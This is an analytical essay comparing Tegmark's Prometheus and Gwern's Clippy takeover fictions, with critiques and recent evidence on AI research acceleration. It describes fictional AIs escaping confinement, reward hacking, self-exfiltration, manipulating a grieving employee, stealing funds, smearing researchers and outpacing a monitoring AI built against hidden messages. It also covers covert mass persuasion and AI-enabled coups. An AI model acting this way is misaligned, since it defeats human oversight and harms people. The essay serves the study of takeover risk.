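# Two fictional AI takeovers as arguments: Tegmark's Omega Team (2017) and Gwern's Clippy (2022)

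## Why arguments about AI takeover came to be told as stories

An AI takeover is a so far hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence (AI), or a small group of people using one, gains lasting control over the world without the consent of the rest of humanity. People who warn of a takeover are soon asked how it could happen. A computer program has no army and no hands, and it runs on machines that people own and can switch off. Sceptics therefore want to know what the program would do first, what it would do next, and why nobody would stop it. A takeover scenario answers these questions step by step, as either fiction or analysis.

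Two writers answered with short stories. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, opened *Life 3.0* (2017), a book for general readers, with a story about a company team that uses a secret AI called Prometheus to take over the world. The science magazine Nautilus ran an excerpt as *The Last Invention of Man*. In Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), an AI escapes from a routine training run and kills everyone. Gwern, who writes long essays online, wrote for readers who follow machine learning research and doubt that today's methods could lead to such an outcome. In the opening note, Gwern proposes a takeover "using solely known sorts of NN & scaling effects", meaning kinds of neural network that already existed and their known tendency to become more capable as they grow.

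The main difference between the stories is that people use an AI to take over in Tegmark's, while the AI takes over by itself in Gwern's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists these as two separate dangers, and a defence against one may not help against the other.

The economist Robin Hanson made the sceptic's demand in a 2008 blog debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist reviewing the business plan of an invented firm, UberTool. The firm would improve its tools, use the better tools to improve them again, keep the results to itself, and emerge only when its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

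Hanson then offered the closest real case he knew. Douglas Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience. Few teams have had such a head start on such a general technology, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why anyone who found UberTool hard to believe should believe in an AI that does the same thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist on the other side of the debate, thought that much depended on how quickly the output of one round of improvement becomes the input of the next, and that this helped explain why Engelbart's team didn't take over the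 planet as human brains had.

For a while the people most worried about AI avoided stories. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, said in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) that it wanted "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". But abstract analysis didn't answer sceptics who asked how an AI would take over. In 2014 *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, still listed concrete AI paths to world influence as a topic that needed investigating.

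### The ideas behind both stories

The oldest of these is an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Tegmark quotes the passage in full to explain why his fictional team trains Prometheus above all to program AI systems. Good also thought it more probable than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century, a line that the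 science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He was wrong about the date, but his argument does not depend on it.

The process Good described is now called recursive self-improvement: an AI improves its own design, and the improved version does so again, faster or better. His argument does not establish how fast this happens, and the term covers both fast and slow cases. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will take less than two years in total. If each takes twice as long instead, because the easy improvements were made first, the tenth redesign alone will take 512 years.

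Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that better AI speeds up research while diminishing returns slow it down. They expected the speedup to outweigh the slowdown, partly because there might be enough spare computers to run many copies of the first capable program, and partly because evolution did not optimise humans for intelligence, so intelligence well above ours is probably possible. These are reasons to take a quick rise seriously, but they don't measure how quick it would be.

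A fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or "foom", is an AI's rise from below human ability to far above it within hours, days or weeks. In a soft takeoff, the change comes slowly and in small increments, as Bess (2020) explains in *Plan B for Strong AI*, a book excerpt. The book also uses an invented vignette about an android to show what a hard takeoff might look like.

What an AI would do with its new ability is the subject of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, a takeover might have four phases:

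1. Before the critical point, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself.
2. In the phase of recursive self-improvement, the AI does most of that work and an intelligence explosion follows.
3. During covert preparation, the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be harmless and, if it has to, escapes human control.
4. In overt implementation, it carries out the plan in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset so that they cannot resist.

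Bostrom also named six skills that would matter most: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He called a skill a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded what the rest of civilisation could muster together. An AI need not start with all six, since one that is good enough at AI research could build the others. The phases fit Gwern's plot fairly directly. They fit Tegmark's less directly, because humans do much of the covert preparation in his story.

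The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the step from intelligence to power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis pointed out that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Perhaps, he suggested, a supercomputer would be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. This is a fair objection to the analogy, and a concrete story is supposed to answer this kind of doubt by showing what the extra intelligence makes possible at each step.

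Speed matters in both plots because it affects whether rivals can prevent a unipolar outcome, in which a single AI, company or group ends up in control and no rival can check it. If the leader goes from mediocre to far beyond human in a week, a competitor six months behind has no time to catch up. If the same climb takes ten years, competitors can copy the leader, poach its staff, buy its product or call in a regulator. Hanson listed factors that narrow the gap between first and second place, including information leaks, shared standards and firms' need for one another's products. He thought information leaking more easily was the main reason farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than the origin of life did, and he took this as a good sign for the future.

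Boxing means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a few monitored channels. Tegmark's team keeps Prometheus off the internet and lets it send only messages and documents to one computer. Gwern's researcher gives the AI live web access because it has to practise on real websites. An owner might choose to open the box because a competitor is earning more with an unconfined AI, or because the owner trusts the AI. Much of the older discussion assumed that the owner would want the box shut and the AI would try to get out.

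### One path or many

A story is well suited to refuting the claim that an AI takeover is impossible, because that claim covers every path, and a single path with no impossible step disproves it. Business planners use scenarios within the same limit. Aalto University's *What are scenarios* describes scenarios as concerned with what could happen, not with what is likely. Problems arise when a story also gives readers a sense of how probable a takeover is.

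A scenario can seem plausible at every step and still be less likely than not. Suppose it has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Now suppose there are five independent routes to a takeover, each with only a 10% chance of succeeding. The chance that all five fail is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%, which is higher than the chance of the ten-step scenario.

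*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two ways of modeling risk. In a conjunctive model, disaster requires several conditions to hold together, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. The entry's example is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them. The example is a 2022 essay by Nate Soares arguing that ruin is likely. Real risks mix the two. A takeover story describes one conjunction of events, and the total risk of a takeover also includes all the other possible stories that nobody has written.

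This is the main point of Kaj Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). In a blog post about it, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala concedes to critics that the usual scenario, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and conquers the world, carries a lot of burdensome detail. He responds by varying the details. The AI might escape, or its owners might release it for profit. It might stay confined as an adviser whose advice has never been wrong, so that nobody dares to overrule it. There might be several AIs. An AI might not need to be superintelligent across the board if it were good enough at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people. Some of these paths lead to a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more, but not to a takeover.

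So a critic who finds an impossible step in Gwern's story has ruled out only that path. In the example with five routes, ruling one out lowers the total probability from 41% to 34%.

But the example assumes that the five routes are independent. If they all need the same thing, such as an AI that can plan over months without supervision, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and in the extreme case the total probability is no higher than 10%. Sotala's routes do overlap. His 2016 post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* notes that an AI which had gradually gathered power might also find a way to make itself far more capable. Listing many routes is therefore a good reply to someone who has refuted one of them, but a weaker reply to someone who doubts what they have in common.

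Human intuition handles combined probabilities badly. Under the conjunction rule, two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reports a test of whether people follow this rule. The participants were 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Adding the invasion more than tripled the average estimate (geometric mean), from 0.14% to 0.47%.

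The invasion supplies a cause for the break. People find it natural to judge how likely the break would be *given* an invasion, and Tversky and Kahneman proposed that this higher figure raises their estimate of both happening together. They called the error the conjunction fallacy. They accepted that scenarios can establish that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them as the main tool for judging probability, in part because people favour a chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, as with the ten-step story and the five long shots. They said they designed their problems to provoke the error, so the factor of three shouldn't be applied to stories about AI, but the direction of the error matters. Each plausible detail that Tegmark or Gwern adds makes the story feel more real, even though it also makes the story less probable.

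People make this mistake less often when they also estimate the parts of a combination separately. In one problem about heart attacks and age, 65% of respondents rated the combination as more likely than the single event. That fell to 31% when the researchers also asked for a separate estimate of the other event in the combination, and to 11% when they also phrased the questions in terms of 100 men instead of percentages. A reader of a takeover scenario can similarly estimate the probability of each step before judging the whole.

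### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky made a further complaint about stories in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), a response to people who bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when they hear about advanced AI. Without believing the films are true, these people treat them as something like historical cases, as if the events had happened on another planet and we could learn from them. Fictional evidence here means invented events that people treat as observations about the real world.

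Part of Yudkowsky's objection is that storytellers choose what is fun to watch. He borrows Bostrom's observation that hardly any film shows humankind suddenly going extinct without warning, though that may be far more probable than a war which human heroes win. Correcting for this bias would not be enough, because a story cannot express uncertainty. In Yudkowsky's parody, a hero boards an alien ship with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A forecaster can write that way, but a novelist has to pick one course of events and fill it with detail.

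Yudkowsky also thought that a vivid story makes people start in the wrong place. He says that asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, jumps to a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so 98 bits would cut 2 to the power of 100 possibilities down to four. Nearly all the evidence is needed to reach those four, and someone who starts with the film has skipped that step. Yudkowsky admits to making a similar mistake. In an argument about brain implants, he once defended a character from a Vernor Vinge novel on the grounds that the man had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional.

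This applies less to Tegmark and Gwern than to Hollywood, since both wrote in order to argue, and Gwern ties the plot to published research that a reader can look up. But each still had to choose one possible future and decide what both the attackers and the defenders would do. Gwern's AI slips past the alarms, and Tegmark's team keeps its secret from the rest of the company, because the writer chose that outcome. Evidence that such things happen has to come from outside the story, from how often real alarms miss real intruders and how long real companies have kept secrets of that size.

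## 2017: Tegmark's story of a company that takes over with a secret AI

Most employees of the company in Tegmark's story see the Omega Team as likeable dreamers, decades away from their goal. The team encourages this view because it is very close to building an AI with general, human-like abilities. The chief executive chose its members for ambition and idealism as well as skill (Tegmark, 2017). He warns them that governments would go as far as kidnapping to stop them or steal their code. They go ahead because they believe someone less idealistic will do it if they don't.

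### From piecework to $100 million a day

At 9 a.m. on a Friday, the team sets Prometheus to work on redesigning itself. Prometheus is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems, but so fast that it does thousands of person-years of work in the time they take to finish a drink. Version 2.0 is ready by 10 a.m., version 5.0 by 2 p.m. and version 10.0 by nightfall. Progress seems to the Omegas to be accelerating, but the versions don't come any faster. The first redesign takes an hour, and the next three average an hour and twenty minutes each. For progress to be accelerating, each redesign would have to achieve more than the one before, and Tegmark's story in Nautilus includes no figures for that.

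The team first earns money on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small online tasks for pay, such as transcribing audio or classifying images. Prometheus 10.0 can do about half the kinds of task acceptably well. It writes a small single-purpose program for each of these, and the team runs the programs on rented Amazon computers under thousands of invented identities. The team earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing. Customers pay after about eight hours and the team reinvests the money, so its funds double every eight hours until it is making about $1 million a day, the most it can make without attracting attention.

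Tegmark's compound-interest arithmetic is right. At the 9% hourly return he gives, money roughly doubles every eight hours (1.09^8 is 1.99), which produces the eightfold daily growth he mentions. He doesn't give a starting sum, but a modest $18,000 on Friday evening would grow to $144,000 by Saturday evening and $1.15 million by Sunday evening, a profit of about $1 million in the last 24 hours. It is more doubtful that the MTurk market is large enough. Tegmark describes tens of thousands of people competing for work there. If 50,000 of them earn $20 a day each, their combined pay is $1 million, and the Omegas would need all of it to make that profit.

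The team then considers computer games. It expects that Prometheus could make a hit in a day with $1 million of computing, and that the game might bring in $250 million in a week. That is about eight doublings in eight days, or 3% an hour. Tegmark calls this "slightly worse" than the MTurk return, which is an understatement. In a week, doubling every day turns $1 into $128, while MTurk's eightfold daily growth turns it into about $2.1 million. But MTurk is already close to its limit, and the Omegas think a range of games could earn them $10 billion before long.

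The Omegas turn the games down because of the risk of escape. They don't know how Prometheus's goals will change as it redesigns itself, and nobody can fully understand a complicated program it writes. Such a program might copy itself across the internet. The Omegas therefore run the MTurk programs inside a simulated computer, nicknamed Pandora's Box, that has no network connection. For transcription, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. The team's system then wipes the box's memory and reinstalls the program so it can't learn from one job to the next. A game won't run in such a box because it needs the full hardware of the player's computer. A curious player might also find the box and look inside.

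So the team gives up games and the rest of the software market, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Later, for the same reason, it refuses to build robotic factories that Prometheus could control directly. It stays out of the stock market for different reasons. New rules on derivatives limit what it could earn there, and Tegmark adds that trading on hacked inside information would draw unwanted attention.

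That leaves digital products that people can easily understand, and the team chooses animated films. By Sunday morning Prometheus can watch a two-hour film in about a minute. By Sunday night it has made one of its own, using up most of that day's MTurk profit, and some of the Omegas cry at the ending. Their website opens the following Friday. The first episode of each series is free and the others cost 49 cents. The company claims that independent studios in places such as Yakutsk supply the shows, and it hires real screenwriters who know nothing about Prometheus. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three. At 49 cents each, $100 million a day is about 204 million paid episodes.

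### From inventions to government

The team spends this money on new technology. It hires scientists and engineers in several places and gives them research reports by Prometheus, pretending that colleagues at other sites wrote them. Within two years they are making better computer hardware than anyone else. The team keeps this hardware for Prometheus. Front companies sell the other inventions, including a battery that charges in under a minute and a wire that superconducts at room temperature. Robots gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport and farming. The companies spend much of their profit on community projects and often hire the people who lost their jobs.

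Within a year of the launch, the Omegas also run free news channels without advertising. They hire good journalists, expose real scandals and give each political faction its own channel, making the channels appear to have separate owners. These become the most trusted news sources in the world. About two years after the launch, the Omegas begin trying to change people's views. They use the channels to calm old conflicts, and their free online courses include "persuasion sequences", in which each video shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes the viewer want to watch the next one.

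Public support then grows for seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to government social services, military spending cuts, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Their hidden purpose is to weaken everyone who already holds power. Smaller budgets and open borders weaken states, while companies take over the services states used to provide. Democracy helps because the Omegas' media can influence who wins elections. Buying goodwill is cheap because the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4% of the world's income before Prometheus, so doubling their income would cost about that much.

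Parties that adopt the slogans win landslides with candidates Prometheus has picked. The companies set up a charity called the Humanitarian Alliance, whose budget eventually exceeds those of all governments combined. Coups and uprisings remove the few dictators who resist, and the Alliance in effect becomes a world government.

The story stops there and leaves open what the Omegas want to do with their power. They never lose control of Prometheus, and humanity doesn't go extinct. Most voters think life is getting better. It is still an AI takeover, because people outside the team don't know who is in charge and so can't consent to the Omegas' rule or vote them out.

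### How the book revises its own story

In chapter 4 of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) returns to the plan and looks for flaws in it. He says he chose extreme scenarios, which aren't necessarily the most likely, because people should prepare for them unless they can convince themselves that they are extremely unlikely. He then changes the plot in several ways.

In one version, the chief executive turns out to have goals like Stalin's. Prometheus reads every message, and everyone has to wear a bracelet that reports their position and conversations and can inject a lethal toxin. The automated system would carry out massacres that human police might refuse to. In another version, armed agents raid the headquarters and seize the AI for their government. Tegmark thinks it would be hard to hide such a large project from state surveillance even with the technology of 2017. This is a serious concession,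 since the original plan depends on years of secrecy.

He also thinks Prometheus would probably try to escape, even if the Omegas had given it the goal of helping humanity. He compares it to the only adult left alive, locked in a cell by five-year-olds who want help. An adult who cared about the children would still try to get out, because teaching them to read and then passing them instructions would be a very slow way to get food planted. Prometheus would likewise achieve its goal faster without the Omegas' supervision.

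Tegmark considers a successful escape "highly likely". In his main example, Prometheus identifies a recently widowed team member, Steve, by his typing and spelling. It shows him a simulation of his wife, built from her videos and writing, and the simulation persuades him to connect her old laptop to the terminal. Prometheus plants software on the laptop, which has had no security updates since she died. Once Steve takes the laptop home, the software spreads to other computers through a neighbour's wireless network. One of those computers then breaks into the machine that guards Prometheus, which is poorly defended against attacks from outside.

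A rule that two people must always be present might have prevented this, so Tegmark adds other routes. Prometheus could hide an attack on outdated video players in one of its films, or a puzzle that leads a viewer to run a secret program. The Omegas chose films because they thought films were safe. Once free, Prometheus earns its first million on MTurk in a day, sells the games the team had been afraid to sell, and secretly uses a fifth of the processing power of the players' computers. Tegmark expects the Omegas to lose control of Prometheus, although they keep it in the prelude.

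The chapter also covers slower takeoffs and less one-sided outcomes. Tegmark notes that all his versions so far combine a fast takeoff with a unipolar outcome, and that experts disagree about both. In a takeoff lasting decades, competition would push the price of MTurk tasks down to almost nothing and end the other businesses' huge profits, which depended on a monopoly.

If the first human-level AI cost $1 million for each hour of human-level work, its owner would keep paying people to improve it. An intelligence explosion begins only when the AI's work becomes much cheaper than a programmer's wages. Prometheus can then improve within hours because the Omegas have a "hardware overhang", meaning they already own far more computing power than good software would need. An AI that needed new hardware at each step might have to wait months or years.

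### Hanson's critique

Robin Hanson, who had asked for UberTool's business plan in 2008, reviewed the book in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He found the opening premise very hard to believe. In the story, a small team that nobody regards as a threat somehow knows how to start recursive self-improvement. Within five hours its system is superhuman at programming AI, and after about five more it can do half the tasks on MTurk. Within three days it reads and writes like a person and makes world-class films. It does this without vast hardware or large datasets on how people performed such tasks, and no other team comes close.

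Hanson concluded that Tegmark must believe in a simple, undiscovered software design that makes a computer more intelligent in general and then lets it learn any specific skill quickly. People don't learn that way. Students mostly pick up specific skills, and they struggle to apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. Technology has also mostly advanced gradually, with leading teams only modestly ahead. The closest precedent Hanson could think of was the human ability to talk, reason and copy one another. That ability did not appear suddenly, and humans then took roughly a million years to take over.

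Hanson therefore expected a detailed argument for why AI would be different, and found five short claims. Tegmark suspects that simple and powerful AI designs exist. He also claims that a team that grew fast enough in secret could not be caught, that human coordination has expanded over history, and that a world with several superintelligent AIs seems unstable. Finally, he says people should be humble because nobody knows what will happen. Hanson was "underwhelmed". He thought that a suspicion is weak evidence, and that the claim about a fast-growing team doesn't show that any team will grow that fast. He also thought that a slow trend towards coordination doesn't imply that one AI will soon rule everything.

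Hanson is wrong about the hardware, because Prometheus runs on long rows of racks in a vast room and has a local copy of much of the web. Tegmark attributes its rapid progress to this abundance in chapter 4. Hanson has a better case on the speed. Tegmark argues that if an AI's power grows in proportion to the power it already has, it will keep doubling at regular intervals. If dP/dt = kP, the doubling time is ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. That formula fits a doubling every five hours and a doubling every five years equally well. To predict doublings within hours, one needs a reason to think that k is large and that further improvements won't become much harder to find. Tegmark says they could become either harder or easier to find.

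Tegmark's best reply is that he was not making a forecast. He says that for each of his scenarios, he knows at least one respected AI researcher who considers it a real possibility. That may be enough to justify precautions, but it doesn't answer Hanson's question about probability.

Not every reviewer shared Hanson's doubts. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018) accepts that an AI might go from human level to far beyond it in "one human sleep cycle", and mentions that computing power at constant cost has doubled about every two years. But that trend helps estimate when computers might match a brain, and is much less useful for estimating how quickly an AI would improve after that. Kirkus Reviews thought the book "expert but often wildly speculative".

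### Impett's doubt about learning from text

In *Prometheus Wired*, a review for New Left Review, Leonardo Impett objected to the way Prometheus learns. Tegmark had argued that any universal computer can carry out the same computations, whatever its material, and that intelligence therefore "needs no body, only an internet connection". Impett replied that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. No AI researcher would dispute the mathematics of universal computers, he wrote, but many would doubt that a machine can learn about our world from Wikipedia and Twitter without a body to touch and change things.

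Language models in the following years learned to program, translate and write stories largely from text. Those tasks cover much of what Prometheus does in its first weekend, so Impett's doubt looks too strong as an objection to that part of the plot. The objection is stronger later, when Prometheus gives engineers reports on "novel physical effects" worked out without a laboratory. The engineers test them, but this takes little time in the story because Prometheus is nearly always right. Faster reading can't settle a question in physics if the text and videos in its database don't contain enough information. Somebody has to run experiments, and some will fail.

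### The plan compared with 2025 and 2026

AI now helps to build better AI, but improvement takes months, whereas Prometheus improves in hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured models' time horizons for the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons double every four months on METR's original chart and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves were much less certain.

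METR also studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance tentatively accounts for 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck and thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away.

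*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives evidence on the other side. It compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Judgment is another weak point. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI has begun to improve itself in the sense that it speeds up its own development, but Tegmark's Friday improves far faster than anything METR has measured.

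No company has a lead like the Omegas'. The legal scholar Salib (2026) counts three companies at the frontier, "maybe three and a half", and argues that AI is not a natural monopoly. Secrecy still matters to these companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers move faster.

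The Omegas' $100 million a day comes to $36.5 billion a year. They have almost no production costs, and their revenue grows tenfold in two months. Real AI companies' revenue is growing more slowly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Todd also mentions fierce competition from open-source models, which holds prices down, much as Tegmark expected for a market without a monopoly.

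AI has made media cheap to produce but not popular. On the music service Deezer, fully AI-generated tracks make up a large share of uploads but only a small share of plays. Deezer labels these tracks and doesn't recommend them, while the Omegas hide the origin of their shows, so the comparison is a little unfair to the Omegas.

AI can change political opinions, though probably not in the way Tegmark imagined. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The Omegas' channels, by contrast, win people over by being reliable for two years, a strategy that can't be tested well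 in a single conversation.

Policy researchers now study the risk of a small group seizing power with AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could replace those people. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems. The Omegas have that exclusive access, but they are more exposed than the plotters in the paper because they employ journalists, lawyers, engineers and data centre staff all over the world, any of whom might start asking who owns the company.

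## 2022: Gwern's story of an AI that escapes from a training run

The Omegas depend on employees all over the world who might start asking questions. The AI in Gwern's story has no human helpers, and nobody wants it to take over anything. Gwern's own rule also requires him to reach a fast takeoff using only neural networks and scaling effects known in 2022.

### From a routine run to an escape

A reviewer has asked for error bars on a paper, so a researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional technology company, repeats an experiment. He then goes out to the bars of San Francisco. The experiment, HQU, breeds learning programs by running them on a wide range of simulated tasks and favouring those that earn more reward, the score that training adjusts a system to raise. An international agreement requires companies to report any run that uses more than a certain amount of compute, the total calculation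 involved. A reported run needs a month's notice and an ethics board's approval. The HQU run stays under the limit, so no outsider hears of it.

By luck, HQU makes a slightly better choice than usual, and the gains compound. Gwern offers several possible causes, from one extra line of code to a faulty chip, without picking one. At 3 a.m., HQU suddenly finds a new way to solve a whole class of problems. This would look like a small bump on the researcher's graphs, but he isn't watching. HQU now has a concept of itself as an agent in a world, and it works out that its reward comes from software running on computers like its own.

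Then HQU reads an old web page about an AI called Clippy, which behaves well until it is strong enough to pursue its real goal of making paperclips. The training data had been filtered for a list of politically sensitive terms, which didn't include "paperclip". To predict what Clippy will say next, HQU has to model Clippy's motives. It notices that Clippy's situation matches its own, and assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. It then imagines Clippy seizing the computers that set its reward, raising the reward, and taking over the world so that nobody can interfere. HQU doesn't care that people would call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.

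With a 0.001% chance of being Clippy, or one in 100,000, HQU can expect more reward from acting like Clippy if the imagined reward is more than 100,000 times the ordinary one, even if a wrong guess brings no reward. HQU starts to favor things Clippy would do, such as learning to hack, and then treats this as evidence that it is Clippy. The probability it assigns to being Clippy reaches 0.1% and keeps rising by one unit of log odds an hour. With natural logarithms, it would reach 50% about seven hours later. The reasoning is circular, since HQU favors these actions only because it is already considering the idea that it is Clippy. Gwern calls the idea "delusional", so the mistake seems deliberate.

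Unlike Prometheus, HQU has live web access. It breaks into a badly built website and copies itself there. A safe AI wouldn't do that, so the break-in shows that HQU is unsafe. The copy is 50 terabytes, too little data by MoogleBook's standards to set off an alarm.

### From one copy to human extinction

Clippy, as the story now calls it, doesn't know whether anyone has noticed. Hiding for years would give it the best chance of success if nobody has, but the only copy could disappear at any moment if a hunt has begun. Clippy decides to hurry, which Gwern calls the biggest mistake it ever makes. So this takeover is fast partly because of a misjudgment, and by the story's own account, a slower and quieter takeover would have been more likely to work.

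Over the weekend Clippy exploits a flaw in a new cryptocurrency and steals several hundred million dollars. It rents cloud computers at $50 million an hour, inventing people for video calls when a provider wants to talk to the customer. It uses this computing power to find a flaw in widely used software and gains control of a billion suitable devices. On Monday it targets the security and AI researchers who might recognise it, faking inflammatory posts in their style that turn their employers and colleagues against them. A copy of Clippy that writes one reply a second can keep 3,600 people arguing if each waits an hour for an answer.

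The only serious opponent is LevAIthan, a government AI. Its builders have split it into many parts, each below human ability, that communicate only in language people can read. They also replace parts at random with humans or other models to block hidden messages. This makes LevAIthan safer but very slow. It takes much of Monday to tell its overseers to "push the big red button now". The managers have no authority to do that, so they run the system again to rule out a false alarm, and Clippy wrecks the site before the second answer arrives.

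Clippy then trains a much larger successor, Clippy2. People shut down large parts of the internet on Thursday, just as Clippy2 comes online. Clippy2 matches the best humans at almost everything and surpasses them at most things, and within about a month everyone is dead.

Two steps in this plot stretch Gwern's rule. First, HQU learns continually without losing old skills, which the story describes as an advance on the methods of the 2020s. The second, more important step is Clippy's invention of a training method that does decades of work in days. Without it, training a model as large as Clippy2 on hijacked devices would take so long that people would stop it first, and the plot would fail. Going from twenty years to two days, for example, is a speedup of about 3,650 times, which no scaling effect known in 2022 provides.

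### The compute figures

HQU ran for one day on 4,096 chips, each equivalent to at least eight ordinary devices, which makes 32,768 device-days. Clippy uses half of its billion devices for research. Over seven days that comes to 3.5 billion device-days, or about 107,000 times as much, so Gwern's figure of 100,000 is right on these assumptions. Clippy doesn't have the devices until Sunday, but five days would still give about 76,000 times as much.

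The billion devices are harder to accept. Gwern counts machines with strong enough processors, such as separate graphics cards, and says manufacturers make over 100 million a year. A billion would be close to ten years' production. Most of these cards are also in Windows PCs, while the software flaw in the story is in Linux.

Gwern makes a mistake in the next calculation. HQU's run was about a hundredth the size of LevAIthan's, so Clippy has used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest earlier run. The story's general formula is that if something grows *k*-fold in each period, the last period accounts for (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total. For *k* = 1,000 that is 99.9%, but Gwern gives Clippy's share as 90%, which would be correct for *k* = 10. Gwern also assumes that the largest runs doubled in size every 18 months. On that assumption, all the runs before Clippy's add up to about twice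 the largest of them, and Clippy's share is 1,000/1,002, or 99.8%. The mistake understates Clippy's lead but doesn't affect the plot.

A more serious question is how much of this compute Clippy could use. An anonymous commenter on Gwern's story, who had written software for supercomputers, found it absurd that Clippy could spread across cloud machines and come within a factor of 100,000 of its original performance. A loss that large would cancel the whole gain. In the story, Clippy knows its machines have slow connections, so it uses them mainly for searching, which splits easily into separate jobs, and it puts small versions of itself on weak devices. This partly answers the objection, because it is a reasonable way to look for software flaws. But training one huge model requires the machines to keep exchanging results, and for that the story relies on its invented method.

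### Readers' technical objections

Gwern also posted the story on the forum LessWrong, where some readers complained about the number of links and others examined how the AI works. One, who knew most of the cited research, couldn't work out how HQU is built. Several learning processes seem to run inside one another, and it isn't clear which of them becomes Clippy. The reader asked whether Clippy, if it is a single run of an inner process, loses its picture of the world when that run ends. In the story, each episode passes its final weights (the numbers that store what a network has learned) to the next. The same reader also asked why a slightly simpler system hasn't already taken over, if computers in the story can do enormous numbers of such runs. The story attributes this to luck, but it also mentions a study that found such jumps in ability could happen in far more conditions than researchers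 had thought, which makes it stranger that none had happened before.

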